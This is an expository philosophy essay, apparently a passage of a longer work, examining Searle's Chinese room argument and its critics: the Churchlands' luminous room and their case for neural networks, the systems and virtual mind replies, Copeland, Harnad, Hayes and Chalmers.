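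In his 1980 paper, Searle had already called the requirement of equal causal powers a trivial consequence of his premise about brains. MacQueen (1990) challenged him in the same journal with *Not a trivial consequence*. Searle (1990) replied there in *The causal powers of the brain*, subtitled "The necessity of sufficiency".

A believer in strong AI can accept conclusion 2. In a review for The New York Review of Books, Searle quotes one of the book's editors, who expects thinking machines to get their causal powers from their design and programs, not from what they are made of. The editor and Searle could agree that a thinking machine needs the brain's power to cause a mind. They disagree about whether a program can supply that power, which is the subject of conclusion 1.

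The Churchlands ask Searle which of the brain's causal powers a thinking machine would need. They argue that it wouldn't need all of them. A machine could think without being able to smell bad when it rots, just as it can fly without laying eggs. It would need only the powers relevant to thinking, but which powers those are is still an open question. The Churchlands suspect that Searle requires the right biochemistry. He does write that specific biochemical properties enable brains to cause mental phenomena, but he denies that only a biological system could think.

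Searle's phrase, then, names something unknown without explaining it. He could fairly reply that he never claimed to explain it, and he says himself that science is largely ignorant of how brains produce mental states. A person can know that a blueprint of an engine won't pull a car without knowing how engines work. Searle can likewise deny that a program is enough for a mind without having a theory of what is enough.

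The gap is a bigger problem for Searle's contrast between neurons and symbols. Nobody can tell by looking at a firing neuron why it should contribute to a thought about an election, just as a person who reads no Chinese can't tell what a character means by looking at it. Searle accepts that neurons produce meaning because brains evidently have thoughts, even though nobody can explain how. So not seeing how symbols would produce meaning doesn't show that they can't. His account of thirst doesn't close the gap, because it traces the cause of a feeling without explaining what makes one pattern of firing a thought about an election and another a thought about the weather.

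## The Churchlands' case that brainlike machines might think

The Churchlands' reply also starts from the fact that nobody knows how brains produce meaning. They argue that nobody can therefore rule out other ways of producing it before the research is done. They first defend classical AI against Searle's argument, then explain why they expect classical AI to fail anyway, and recommend machines organised more like brains. They conclude only that such machines might think.

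### The charge of begging the question

The Churchlands describe classical AI as a bet that the right manipulation of symbols, suitably connected to inputs and outputs, will produce the mental states people have. Axiom 3 amounts to denying that it can, so using the axiom as a premise begs the question against researchers who have made the bet. They have no reason to accept it, so Searle cannot use it to show that their research is hopeless. The Churchlands allow that axiom 3 may be true, but deny that Searle knows it is.

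Searle would cite the Chinese room as evidence, but the Churchlands answer that its force comes from what people can't imagine, which has often been a poor guide. In the 18th century the philosopher George Berkeley found it unintelligible that compression waves in the air could be sound. William Blake and Goethe could not conceive of light as small particles, and even in the 20th century some people could not believe that lifeless matter, however organised, could make a living thing. The Churchlands' luminous room applies the same lesson to an invented argument about light. These cases don't show that Searle is wrong, since some things that seem inconceivable are impossible, but the Churchlands only need to show that the question is open.

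The Churchlands can consistently reject axiom 3 while agreeing with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese. If the room passes the Turing test and still understands nothing, that shows only that its program is not enough for semantics, whereas axiom 3 covers every possible program. The Churchlands give no separate reason for agreeing with Searle about the room. Their later remarks suggest that they doubt a machine of that design could think, a judgement that new evidence could overturn. They praise critics who insist that the whole room does understand Chinese, since they think those critics are right to reject axiom 3, though mistaken about the room.

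Searle could reply that the room stands for any program, since he could follow whatever rules the programmers gave him and still learn no Chinese. That reply would succeed if the man's failure to understand showed that the whole system doesn't understand, but the critics whom the Churchlands praise reject that inference.

### The wrong architecture

The Churchlands base their own doubts about classical AI on its record, chiefly its slow vision programs and its trouble finding relevant knowledge. They attribute both failures to architecture, the way a machine organises its storage and processing.

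*Neural Representation and Neural Computation* (1990), by Patricia Churchland and Sejnowski, one of NETtalk's two designers, gives the clearest version of the argument about speed. They note that a person can recognise an object or answer a simple true-or-false question in about half a second. Signals between neurons are slow enough that each step of the computation must take about 5 milliseconds, which leaves time for only about 100 steps in a row. Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard had named this limit the "hundred-step rule" in 1982. A conventional program can do very little in 100 steps, so the brain must do a great deal at each one.

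The difference in architecture would also explain why people recognise faces easily but struggle with long calculations and simple proofs in logic, while the reverse is true of conventional computers.

Finding relevant knowledge is hard for a similar reason. A conventional computer stores each item at a numbered address, apart from the processor that uses it, so a program must either know the item's address or search for it. According to Churchland and Sejnowski, brains seem to store information in the connections between the neurons that process it, and to retrieve it by content. Part of a familiar pattern, such as a glimpse of a predator's outline, can bring back the rest without a search through a list.

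The timing evidence supports less than the Churchlands want it to. Their "SM machine" (symbol-manipulating machine) is both serial and symbolic, but the hundred-step rule counts only against long serial computations. A machine that applied many symbolic rules at once could also finish in 100 steps. Retrieval by content also only partly solves the knowledge problem, because completing a familiar pattern is easier than working out which of a million facts matter in a new situation.

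Churchland and Sejnowski also argue against symbolic theories by pointing to animals and to infants who cannot yet talk. If thinking consists of manipulating sentences in an inner language, then either these creatures have a rich inner language, for which there is no evidence, or they think in an entirely different way from adult humans, which would require a sudden break in evolution. Churchland and Sejnowski find neither option credible. A defender of symbolic theories could still accept the first option and look for the evidence, since by the Churchlands' own standards the matter is empirical.

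### How brains differ from conventional computers

The Churchlands contrast brains with ordinary computers in three respects. First, brains are parallel. A desktop computer of 1990 took in data 8, 16 or 32 elements at a time, whereas the retina sends almost a million separate signals at once to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay station deep in the brain, which processes them together. Neurons also have far more connections than computer components do. Churchland and Sejnowski give figures of 80,000 or more inputs for a Purkinje cell, a neuron in the cerebellum, and 10,000 or more outputs for some neurons in the cortex.

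Neurons are also fairly simple devices with an analog response. A neuron's firing rate rises and falls continuously with its input, much as a sigmoid unit's output does, whereas a digital component switches between fixed values.

Finally, when one group of neurons in the brain sends fibres to another, the second group often sends fibres back. The Churchlands say these recurrent projections let the brain adjust how it processes sensory input and let its activity continue partly independently of outside stimuli.

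Paul Churchland later described what a network gains from such loops in *Catching Consciousness in a Recurrent Net*. A network without them gives one fixed response to each input. If a higher layer feeds back to a lower one, its earlier results can bias the lower layer toward one category over others, a simple form of attention. The lower layer also receives a summary of its own recent activity, which gives the network a short-term memory and lets it recognise things that unfold over time, such as a bouncing ball or the grammar of a spoken sentence. Churchland offered these points as part of a theory of consciousness, but the account of memory and sequence doesn't depend on that theory.

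The network that the Churchlands use as an example in 1990 has three layers, and signals pass only from input to output. It illustrates parallel processing and graded responses but not feedback, which they say makes the brain "a genuine dynamical system". They acknowledge that the network vastly oversimplifies the brain.

### Speed, fault tolerance and storage

The Churchlands credit parallel networks with three advantages. The best known is the speed of parallel processing. The second is fault tolerance. A network can lose quite a few connections with little effect on its output, whereas the failure of one tiny component can stop a conventional computer. The third is distributed storage. A network stores what it has learned across the whole pattern of its connection strengths, and passing an input through those connections retrieves the relevant part within milliseconds.

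The Churchlands accept that parallel networks are worse than classical machines at some tasks. Brains do very badly at tasks that have a small input but require millions of steps, each using the result of the one before, while classical machines do them well. Brains are better at the tasks living creatures usually face, such as telling food from non-food or finding a way through changing surroundings.

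The claim about speed is true only of hardware that works in parallel. NETtalk has 18,320 connections, so a serial computer simulating it must do that many multiplications, one after another, for each letter. Doubling the units in every layer would quadruple the multiplications, but a parallel machine would take no longer than before. On the Churchlands' figures, a human brain has 10¹¹ neurons with an average of at least 10³ connections each, or about 10¹⁴ connections. A serial machine that handled a billion connections a second would need more than a day to update each of them once.

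Searle points out in the companion article that researchers in 1990 usually ran connectionist programs on serial machines because parallel ones were rare. The networks that had impressed the Churchlands therefore mostly lacked the speed advantage of parallel processing. A serial simulation can still show fault tolerance and distributed storage, because those depend on the pattern of weights and not on when the machine does each multiplication.

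On the Churchlands' view, speed cannot be essential to thought, because they say in their reply to the Chinese gym that an enormous and very slow copy of a brain, with people for neurons, would presumably think. The brain's speed, despite its slow parts, is better understood as a clue to how it works. A machine that worked the same way might think even if it were slow.

### Why vector transformers are supposed to escape the Chinese room

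The Churchlands' central claim is that a network transforms vectors and does not manipulate symbols under "structure-sensitive rules". A rule is structure-sensitive if it applies to an expression because of how the expression's parts are arranged. One such rule lets a reasoner infer "P" from any sentence of the form "P and Q", whatever P and Q mean. The man in the Chinese room follows rules of this general kind, since he matches the shapes and order of symbols against instructions. In a simple network, every active unit affects every unit it connects to, in proportion to the weights, and there is no separate step for identifying a form and selecting the rule that fits it.

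The Churchlands say Searle aimed his argument at machines that work basically by applying rules to symbols. A network can at most learn to do this as a skill, so they conclude that the argument does not threaten such vector transformers, even if it is sound. This defence is independent of their objection that axiom 3 is unproven, which would mean Searle has refuted nobody. Even if the axiom is true, he has refuted only classical AI.

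The second defence works only if "syntax" in axiom 3 covers symbols and rules but not the arithmetic of a network. Searle uses the word more broadly, saying that his argument "applies to any computational system", serial or parallel. If he is entitled to the broader reading, a different architecture doesn't avoid the axiom.

David Chalmers (1992), in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, also concludes that connectionist models are less exposed to Searle's argument, but he attributes this to what their parts represent rather than to their architecture. Ordinary computers and neural networks can each carry out any computation the other can, and a connectionist model is still connectionist when it runs on an ordinary computer. A classical program might compute directly on a single symbol for "elephant". In a network with distributed representations, the program computes on units that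 represent nothing individually, and only patterns across many units have content. Such a system still follows rules, he says, but at a level below the one where meaning appears. His version is easier to defend because it still applies when a network runs on serial hardware. It also drops the Churchlands' suggestion that networks escape Searle's argument by not following rules.

### Computers "in a radically different style"

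Searle accepts that brains are computers, but in a sense so loose that a pen also counts as one. The Churchlands make the more substantial claim that the brain computes functions of great complexity, and that finding out which ones is a scientific achievement. In their view, calling it a computer does not imply that it is serial or digital, that anyone programmed it, or that it has software separate from its hardware.

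Churchland and Sejnowski explain why the distinction between software and hardware fits the brain badly. A conventional computer can load a new program without changing its circuits, but when a brain learns, its neurons and their connections change. The brain also has many more than two levels to describe. They list molecules, membranes, cells, circuits, networks, maps and larger brain systems, and several levels of behaviour above those.

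The Churchlands don't expect any of these levels to look like language. Some early biologists reasoned that a newborn's structure had to come from somewhere, so each sperm must contain a tiny human being. They were right that the structure had a source, but DNA looks nothing like a baby. Similarly, the neural processes behind a logical argument must have some structure, but it need not resemble a series of sentences. This analogy removes one reason for believing in an inner language, though it doesn't explain how neural activity comes to mean anything.

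The Churchlands admit that they have no theory of meaning, but they argue that one will have to cover perception, memory, emotion and movement because meaning extends beyond language and beyond humans. A mound of fresh dirt means a gopher to a coyote as well as to a person, and a certain echo means a moth to a bat. The Churchlands warn that such a theory may overturn the intuitions on which Searle relies. It could also confirm some of them, and neither side can claim its support until it exists.

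### Which organisation matters

Because the Churchlands emphasize how a system computes, they reject the Turing test as sufficient proof of a mind. Searle rejects the test because he finds it obvious that a system could pass without attaching meaning to anything. The Churchlands instead cite the failures of classical machines and the strengths of brainlike ones. But those failures mainly suggest that classical machines won't pass the test, and they give little reason to think that a machine that did pass would lack a mind.

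The Churchlands largely agree with classical AI that a machine's material is irrelevant to whether it can think, but they reject its view that the design is irrelevant too. They think a machine would need the right organisation but could probably do without the brain's chemistry, and they cite Carver Mead's electronic retina as early evidence.

Which organisation is right remains open. The Churchlands call it "an empirical matter, to be tried and tested", and say that only research can decide how closely a machine must imitate the brain. Diane Law (1994), in *Searle, Subsymbolic Functionalism and Synthetic Intelligence*, starts from the view that none of the standard replies saves symbolic AI from Searle's argument, but she reaches a similar position. In her view, machines might still think if researchers considered only architectures that resemble the brain's physical structure. Neither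 proposal can be tested until somebody specifies which features of the brain a machine must share.

In *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (2026), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Churchland's former doctoral student Matthew Brown applies his teacher's ideas to current AI. He notes that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have mostly replaced recurrent networks, which use feedback. He concedes that this makes current systems less biologically realistic, but argues that it makes no significant difference to Churchland's account, because transformers do some of the same work by other means and are still layers of units joined by weights. If he is right, the organisation that matters is much more general than the brain's. But the Churchlands singled out feedback as especially important to how brains work, so a critic could use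 their article to argue that transformers lack something a thinking machine needs.

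## The case that a running program could understand

Searle and the Churchlands disagree about machines built like brains, but they agree that nothing in the Chinese room understands Chinese. Many of Searle's other critics reject this. They think the right program might produce understanding whenever it runs, even if a man who knows no Chinese runs it by hand. They don't have to claim that Schank's story program understands, only that some program good enough to hold a real conversation might.

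### The systems reply

Defenders of the systems reply accept that the man in the room understands no Chinese, but they hold that the whole system does. The system also includes the rule book, the stock of symbols and the scratch paper. The man is only the part that does the job of a computer's central processor, fetching one rule at a time and carrying it out.

Functionalists have a reason to look at the whole system, because they define mental states by their causal role. On their view, the state that makes the room answer correctly about the burned hamburger might be a belief about the hamburger. That state consists of marks on paper and entries in a book, which the man may be unable to read but which still guide the room's answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Margaret Boden makes the related point that readers naturally take the man's point of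 view, because he is conscious and a processor isn't, and so overlook the system as a whole.

Searle's opponents had not always been clear about whether the computer or the program was supposed to understand. The encyclopedia notes that a 1978 paper by Schank attributes understanding to the computer in its title but to the program in its text. The difference matters because Searle puts himself in the computer's place and reports that he does not understand. If the claim was about the program rather than the computer, his report doesn't refute it.

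Searle found the systems reply hard to take seriously. In 1990 he recalled asking one of its proponents, "Do you mean the room understands Chinese?" and being told yes. In a letter that Daniel Dennett quoted in The New York Review of Books, Searle wrote that bits of paper add nothing to the powers of the man's brain. Dennett answered that Searle had misunderstood the reply, since nobody claims that the larger system gives the man special powers. Dennett is right about that, because Searle's remark would count against the systems reply only if the understanding had to take place in the man's brain, which its defenders deny.

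### Memorising the whole system

In his main answer, Searle supposes that the man memorises the rules and the symbols, does every calculation in his head, and works outdoors, so that no part of the system is outside him. The man still doesn't know which symbol means "hamburger", so he doesn't understand Chinese. Searle concludes that the system can't understand it either, because it is just a part of him.

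The philosophers David Cole and Ned Block replied that the man would not thereby become the system. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their view, the result would be more like a case of multiple personality, with one subject who knows only English and another who knows only Chinese. We could then conclude nothing about the Chinese speaker from the English speaker's ignorance. Tim Maudlin reached the same conclusion in a 1989 paper, mainly about consciousness, where he wrote that Searle had done nothing to rule out "simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities".

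Searle had anticipated a version of this rejoinder in 1980 and offered three arguments against it. In one, he said that the two supposed subsystems are not even remotely alike, because the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But this describes what the man knows as he follows the rules. It settles the matter only if the man must also know anything the Chinese subject knows, and Cole and Block deny that he must.

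He also argued that the Chinese subsystem is merely part of the English one, since it consists of an English speaker following rules written in English. But this may not matter. Computers often run an interpreter, a program that carries out the instructions of a second program, and the second program may be able to do things the interpreter can't do alone. John McCarthy, who favoured the systems reply, compared the man to a computer running an interpreter.

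Searle's remaining argument was that the reply would imply that minds are everywhere. If an input, an output and a program in between are enough for understanding, then a stomach might understand too, because somebody could describe digestion as information processing. This argument works against anyone who thinks any program is enough, but it is weaker against someone who requires a program capable of open-ended conversation, unless an observer is free to interpret a stomach as running such a program.

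Searle concluded that the systems reply begs the question, because its defenders insist without argument that the system must understand. That criticism is fair against anyone who infers understanding from good answers alone. But those who say only that the system might understand are making a weaker claim, and they can ask Searle why it couldn't.

### The virtual mind reply

According to the systems reply, the physical system made up of the man, book and paper understands Chinese. Defenders of the virtual mind reply hold that running a program may instead create a new mind, distinct from both the man and that system. Marvin Minsky, and separately Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, suggested this when Searle's paper first appeared. On this view, the question is whether running the program creates any understanding of Chinese, not whether the computer understands it. As a rough analogy, one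 video game console can run two characters with different abilities, neither of which is the console.

Cole later developed the reply by asking what a real conversation with the room would contain. Schank's program answered third-person questions about restaurants, but a program that could pass an unrestricted Turing test would also have to deal with questions such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The Chinese answers would not give Searle's height or say what he ate, and his memories and opinions would play no part in producing them. Cole argues that if anyone understands the questions, it is someone other than Searle.

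He uses a second case to argue that this somebody is distinct from the system as well. In it, one program answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The answers in each language express a different set of memories and beliefs and include a denial of knowing the other language. One subject can't both know Chinese and not know it, so there would seem to be two subjects, and they can't both be identical with the one system that runs them.

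Cole's cases show why the man's ignorance is poor evidence, but they don't show that anyone in the room understands. A novelist can also give two characters incompatible memories, but only the novelist understands anything. Searle would say something similar about the room, since he holds that any meaning in a computer's symbols is in the minds of its programmers and users. That explanation is less convincing for a long conversation about matters the programmers never considered, though the users would still be reading the answers as Chinese.

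The physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that a man's calculations could be accompanied by a disembodied understanding that does not affect his own consciousness. It does sound implausible, but the virtual mind reply predicts that the man will be unaware of this understanding, so his noticing nothing unusual is not evidence against the reply.

### Copeland's analysis of the logic

In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, Copeland rejects Searle's argument without claiming that anything in the room understands. Searle's premise is that no amount of symbol manipulation enables the man to understand Chinese, but his conclusion is about the system, and Copeland points out that it doesn't follow. He compares the argument to saying that a company has never sold pyjamas to Korea because one of its cleaners never has.

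The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Copeland among the defenders of the systems reply, but in this paper he agrees with Searle that the reply begs the question. He also thinks that Schank's program understands nothing, and objects only that Searle's argument doesn't prove this.

The memorisation answer supplies what the original argument lacked. Copeland identifies two extra premises:

- The system is part of the man.
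- If a person cannot do something, no part of that person can do it.

With these added, the argument is valid. Copeland calls the second premise the "Part-Of" principle, notes that Searle never defends it, and offers a counterexample in which AI researchers kidnap a man and imprint a program on a small area of his cortex without affecting his other abilities. The program proves theorems in tense logic, the logic of statements about past and future. Formulas appear on a screen and correct proofs follow, but the man doesn't understand them. Part of him can therefore prove the theorems even though he can't.

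Searle might insist that the man can prove them without realising it. Copeland replies that this would undo the Chinese room argument, where Searle treats the man's report that he understands nothing as decisive. If the kidnapped man can be wrong about what he can do, so can the man who memorised the rules.

The counterexample refutes the principle as Copeland states it, which covers every kind of ability. Searle could retreat to a narrower principle that covers only understanding, and say that the patch of cortex produces proofs without understanding logic, just as the room produces Chinese without understanding it. Copeland expects this retreat to fail, because a part can have any ability its owner lacks if its output goes straight to the outside world. He imagines the researchers making the man's liver emulate a brain, which would give a part of him every kind of mental ability. He adds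 that Searle can't reserve understanding for whole people, since Searle sees nothing odd in saying that his brain understands English. But Searle would deny that an emulation in a liver understands anything, so the liver example assumes part of what is in dispute.

An example with no program in it avoids that difficulty. Suppose surgeons keep a Chinese speaker's living brain inside the body of a man who knows only English, and wire it to its own keyboard and screen. By Searle's axiom that brains cause minds, something inside the man understands Chinese, although he does not. Searle could say that the second brain is inside the man but not part of him. He would then have to explain why the memorised system is part of the man and not merely inside him, since his only stated reason is that nothing in the system lies outside the man.

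The two cases still differ, because the man performs every step of the memorised program himself, whereas the second brain works without his help. Searle could try to use this difference to defend a better principle, that a process someone consciously carries out can't involve any understanding he lacks. He would need an argument for it, since accepting the systems reply amounts to denying it. Copeland's criticism therefore succeeds against the argument Searle gave, but it leaves open whether any program understands.

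### Harnad's defence of Searle

The psychologist Stevan Harnad thinks Searle's argument survives these replies. In a 1989 paper he wrote that it looks valid and "certainly works" against the systems reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought the issue was whether the program itself understands. Defenders of the virtual mind reply could agree with him that the program doesn't, because they say that what understands is a mind the running program creates.

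Harnad took up that reply in a written debate, *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind* (Hayes, Harnad and colleagues, 1992). The debate starts from the fact that people can interpret a running program at several levels, reading binary code as instructions in the programming language LISP, and LISP code as English. Harnad argues that a virtual mind is just an overinterpretation of this kind. In his view, real meaning requires a connection between symbols and objects in the world, and people outside the room find a mind in it only because they can't help reading the symbols as language.

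Harnad is right that a system can be open to an interpretation without having a mind. His opponents can accept this and still say that the program's causal organisation exists whether or not anyone interprets it, and that this organisation produces the mind. Harnad's objection is strongest if saying that a machine runs a program is only a way of describing it.

The computer scientist Patrick Hayes defended virtual minds in the same debate, but he argued that the man in the room doesn't really run the program, because a true implementation must be mindless and mechanical, as a computer is. Searle had listed this as a common objection in 1990. Block answered that a mindful implementation could be just as real, and he seems to have the better case. People who followed calculating rules for a living were called "computers" long before electronic machines existed. Hayes's condition also makes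 it matter what carries out the program, which was supposed to be irrelevant under strong AI.

### How computer scientists responded in 1990

Not all computer scientists supported the systems reply. In *Turing, Searle, and Thought*, Nick Bourbaki, a consultant to the software company Lucid, summarised the objections to Searle's 1990 article that were circulating in print, on mailing lists and in conversation. He disagreed with Searle but thought the systems reply was easily refuted by having the man memorise the rules. He added that surgeons or chemists might instead implant the rules in the man's brain.

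The objection Searle met most often was that thought doesn't require intentionality as he defines it. Diabetics can use artificially made insulin, and most people would call it real insulin. By the same reasoning, a machine's thought could be real even if it lacked a feature of biological thought. This comparison assumes that thought, like a hormone, is defined by what it does, and Searle rejects that assumption. Other critics went further and compared intentionality to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off. They expected a mature science of thought to drop the concept of intentionality.

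Bourbaki also reported doubts about the thought experiment. He guessed that a machine able to pass the Turing test would need a million times the speed and storage of a fast workstation of the time. If each Chinese symbol took up a two-inch square, the man would need a table about 500 miles on a side, roughly the area of Texas. Applying one rule a second, he might take 100 million years to answer a single hard question. On the same figures, a man who memorised the system would have to hold about 250 trillion symbols in his head. Searle needs this to be possible only in principle, but nobody has any experience of a mind that could do it, so there is little basis for confidence about what such a mind would contain.

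### Why neural networks change nothing of principle

None of these replies relies on neural networks, and the systems and virtual mind replies were both in print six years before the PDP volumes. Their defenders make a claim about running programs in general, and a network simulated on an ordinary computer is also a program. If it could produce understanding there, they would expect it to do so when a man worked through the multiplications with pencil and paper, and his ignorance of Chinese would matter no more to them than before. Copeland's objection to the original argument is equally general, since the inference from the man's lack of understanding to the system's is invalid whatever rules the man follows.

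On whether architecture matters, defenders of the systems reply are closer to Searle than to Churchland and Churchland. Searle aimed his argument at every program, while Churchland and Churchland look for understanding in a different architecture.

Connectionism could still help with a problem that these replies leave unsolved. Anyone who thinks, as Copeland does, that Schank's program understands nothing has to say what a better program would have that this one lacks. The better program might learn from examples, or store information in distributed patterns instead of scripts. Those differences would be a reason to choose one program over another, but the man in the room could run either.

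## The luminous room argument and Searle's answer

The Churchlands deny that the Chinese room supports axiom 3, Searle's premise that syntax is never enough for semantics. They construct a parallel argument about light instead of meaning, and its conclusion is one that physics has refuted. They think readers can learn more from one plainly fallacious copy of a disputed argument than from "a book full of logic chopping". That is true only if the copy resembles the original in the relevant respects, and Searle says it does not.

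### The same argument about light

In 1864 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The Churchlands imagine an opponent who attacks this idea soon afterwards with reasoning like Searle's.

| | Chinese room | Luminous room |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom 1 | Computer programs are formal (syntactic) | Electricity and magnetism are forces |
| Axiom 2 | Human minds have mental contents (semantics) | The essential property of light is luminance |
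| Axiom 3 | Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of nor sufficient for semantics | Forces by themselves are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for luminance |
| Conclusion 1 | Programs are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for minds | Electricity and magnetism are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for light |
| Support for axiom 3 | A man follows rules for Chinese symbols and understands no Chinese | A man pumps a magnet in a dark room and sees no light |

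If Maxwell is right, the man with the magnet is making electromagnetic waves, so the room should be luminous. But it stays pitch-black, so the opponent concludes that nobody could make real light just by moving forces around.

The experiment does not support axiom 3 under either meaning of "luminance". If luminance means brightness that a human eye can detect, the magnet produces none, but this shows only that slow oscillations are invisible, while axiom 3 covers forces of every kind. If luminance means the radiation itself, the man does produce some, but his eyes cannot detect it.

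According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Dennett accused Searle of a similar confusion, between the claim that syntax cannot yield semantics and the claim that syntax cannot yield consciousness of semantics. The man in the Chinese room can testify that he is aware of no Chinese meanings, but this does not settle whether there are any in the room, unless meaning requires awareness, as Searle came to argue.

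### What a hand-held magnet radiates

The Churchlands say the man's magnet is too slow by a factor of 10¹⁵, which is correct to the nearest power of ten. Green light has a frequency of about 5.5 × 10¹⁴ cycles a second and a wavelength of about 550 billionths of a metre. Electromagnetic waves travel at about 300,000 kilometres a second, so a magnet that moves up and down once a second makes a wave about 300,000 kilometres long, more than three-quarters of the distance to the Moon.

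The magnet's radiation is also extremely faint. When the magnet moves, the change in its field spreads at the speed of light, so it reaches distant points after a delay. Because of this delay, part of the field escapes as radiation. Light crosses a five-metre room in about 17 billionths of a second, and a magnet moving back and forth once a second barely shifts in that time. The field across the room therefore lags behind the magnet by almost nothing, and hardly any energy escapes.

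For a magnet whose strength swings back and forth, the average radiated power is:

*P* = *μ*₀*m*²*ω*⁴ / (12π*c*³)

Here *m* is the magnet's peak strength (its magnetic moment), *ω* is 2π times the frequency, *c* is the speed of light and *μ*₀ is the magnetic constant, 4π × 10⁻⁷ in standard units. A strong magnet about the size of a sugar lump has a moment of roughly 1 ampere-square metre. At one cycle a second, the formula gives about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ watts. At that rate, the magnet would take some 6,000 years to radiate the energy of a single photon of green light. The formula assumes that the magnet's strength oscillates, and moving a magnet of constant strength up and down radiates even less.

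The radiated power is proportional to the fourth power of the frequency, so oscillating the magnet ten times faster gives ten thousand times the power. More power at the original frequency would not help the man see anything, because the human retina doesn't respond to waves of that length. But the power is never zero while the magnet keeps moving, so the opponent is wrong to say that the room contains no electromagnetic waves.

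### Maxwell's possible replies

The Churchlands suggest that Maxwell could protest that the magnet moves far too slowly. His opponent would answer that frequency is irrelevant, since the room already contains everything essential to light under Maxwell's own theory. Maxwell could also insist, correctly, that the room is full of light too feeble to notice, but in the 1860s people would have laughed at him.

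The Churchlands think Maxwell can only reply that axiom 3 is false and begs the question, that the dark room proves nothing about the nature of light, and that only research can determine whether electromagnetic waves behave exactly as light does in the right conditions. They recommend that defenders of classical AI answer Searle the same way.

Supporters of strong AI had no evidence in 1990 comparable to the evidence for Maxwell's theory. His theory includes frequency, so he could have calculated that the room would look dark. He had also calculated the speed of electromagnetic waves from electrical measurements, and the result was within a few per cent of the measured speed of light. In the late 1880s Heinrich Hertz produced such waves with electrical equipment and showed that they reflect and refract as light does. Supporters of strong AI had no theory that identified which programs would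 understand, or that predicted how understanding would look to someone working through the program by hand. Maxwell's example gives them a reason to continue their research, but little reason to expect it to succeed.

### Searle's reply: symbols have no causal powers

Searle objects that an argument from analogy is worthless until somebody establishes that the two cases are alike. Physics gives a causal account of light "right down to the ground". Moving charges disturb the electromagnetic field, and the disturbance travels and acts on whatever absorbs it. Formal symbols, he says, have no physical powers to do anything similar, because any medium can carry them.

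Searle also rejects the suggestion to wait for further research. In 1864 scientists still had physical properties of light to discover, but the relevant properties of 0s and 1s are all abstract and computational, and people already know them. He therefore thinks no discovery about symbols could be comparable to the discovery that light consists of electromagnetic waves.

Searle then tries to rescue the analogy by pointing out that any real computer is a piece of hardware that gives things off. His own computers give off heat, a humming noise and sometimes crunching sounds. He sees no compelling logical reason why a computer could not also give off consciousness, although he considers the idea scientifically out of the question. But the consciousness would then come from the machine's physical features, and the basic premise of strong AI is that those features are irrelevant.

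Searle concludes that the Churchlands face a dilemma. If "syntax" means the abstract program, it has no causal powers and is nothing like electromagnetism. If it means the physics of the machine running the program, it is analogous to electromagnetism, but the analogy doesn't support strong AI. He adds that people can read the same symbols as Chinese, as chess moves or as stock-market predictions. This point led him to attack the idea of computation more generally.

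The dilemma is a bigger problem for classical AI than for the Churchlands' own position. They offered the luminous room as the reply that supporters of classical AI ought to make. They themselves can accept that an abstract program cannot think, because they believe that a thinking machine needs the right physical organisation.

Searle also weakens his own answer. He denies that formal symbols have causal powers, then immediately grants them the power "to cause the next step in the program when the machine is running", which in a real machine is a physical event.

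### A running program is a physical process

Several of Searle's critics base their reply on this fact. Dennett pointed out that a program lying on a shelf cannot cause anything, not even a simple addition, so only a running program is a serious candidate for a mind. Margaret Boden argued that Searle was wrong to treat programs as pure syntax, because a program makes a machine do things and these effects give it "a toehold in semantics". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the example of a toaster, which still makes toast even if somebody calls a pale square of bread 0 and a dark one 1, and describes the toaster formally as a device for rewriting 0s as 1s.

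In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers makes the same point with a parody. It goes that recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so carrying out a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. This is a mistake because the crumbliness comes from the baking, not from the words on the page. Chalmers thinks Searle makes the same mistake when he infers that a machine running a program must lack whatever the program lacks.

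The parody succeeds against the short derivation from the axioms, but cakes are a poor model for minds. A recipe includes specific ingredients, and following its steps with sand instead of flour will not produce a cake, because a cake's crumbliness depends on what it is made of. A program does not specify a material, and according to strong AI the material should not matter. Searle could accept that baking makes cakes and still ask why running a program, in any material at all, should make a mind.

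Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, supplies the missing step. He holds that a physical system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. So any two machines that run the same detailed program share a pattern of causes and effects, even if one uses voltages and the other slips of paper. Searle's dilemma leaves out such a pattern, which is physical and so has causal powers, but doesn't depend on any particular hardware. A supporter of strong AI can therefore appeal to it.

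Chalmers still has to show that such a pattern is enough for a mind. He calls a property an "organizational invariant" if it survives every change that preserves the pattern of causal interaction among a system's parts. He admits that most properties are not organizational invariants. An aeroplane on the ground can keep its internal causal organisation, but it isn't flying. A digestive system whose parts have been replaced with pieces of metal no longer digests food, even if the pieces affect one another in the same pattern. He argues that most mental properties do survive such changes, apart from those, like knowledge, that depend partly on the surroundings.

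Light is like digestion by this test. A computer that simulates Maxwell's equations reproduces the pattern of an electromagnetic wave, but it doesn't light up the room, because light requires electric and magnetic fields and not just something organised like them. The physical medium is therefore essential in the Churchlands' example of a successful scientific identification. If meaning also depended on its physical medium, Searle would be right that a simulation of a brain lacks the meaning a brain has.

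Chalmers relies on functionalism to explain belief, learning and perception, which it defines by their causal roles. Searle (1997), in *Consciousness & the Philosophers*, a review of Chalmers's book, calls this theory "utterly implausible", partly because it would allow a system of beer cans or ping-pong balls to have beliefs and pains. That may be a good reason to doubt functionalism, but it is a judgement about plausibility. The 1990 dilemma was supposed to rule out strong AI by logic alone, and it cannot do so while functionalism remains an option.

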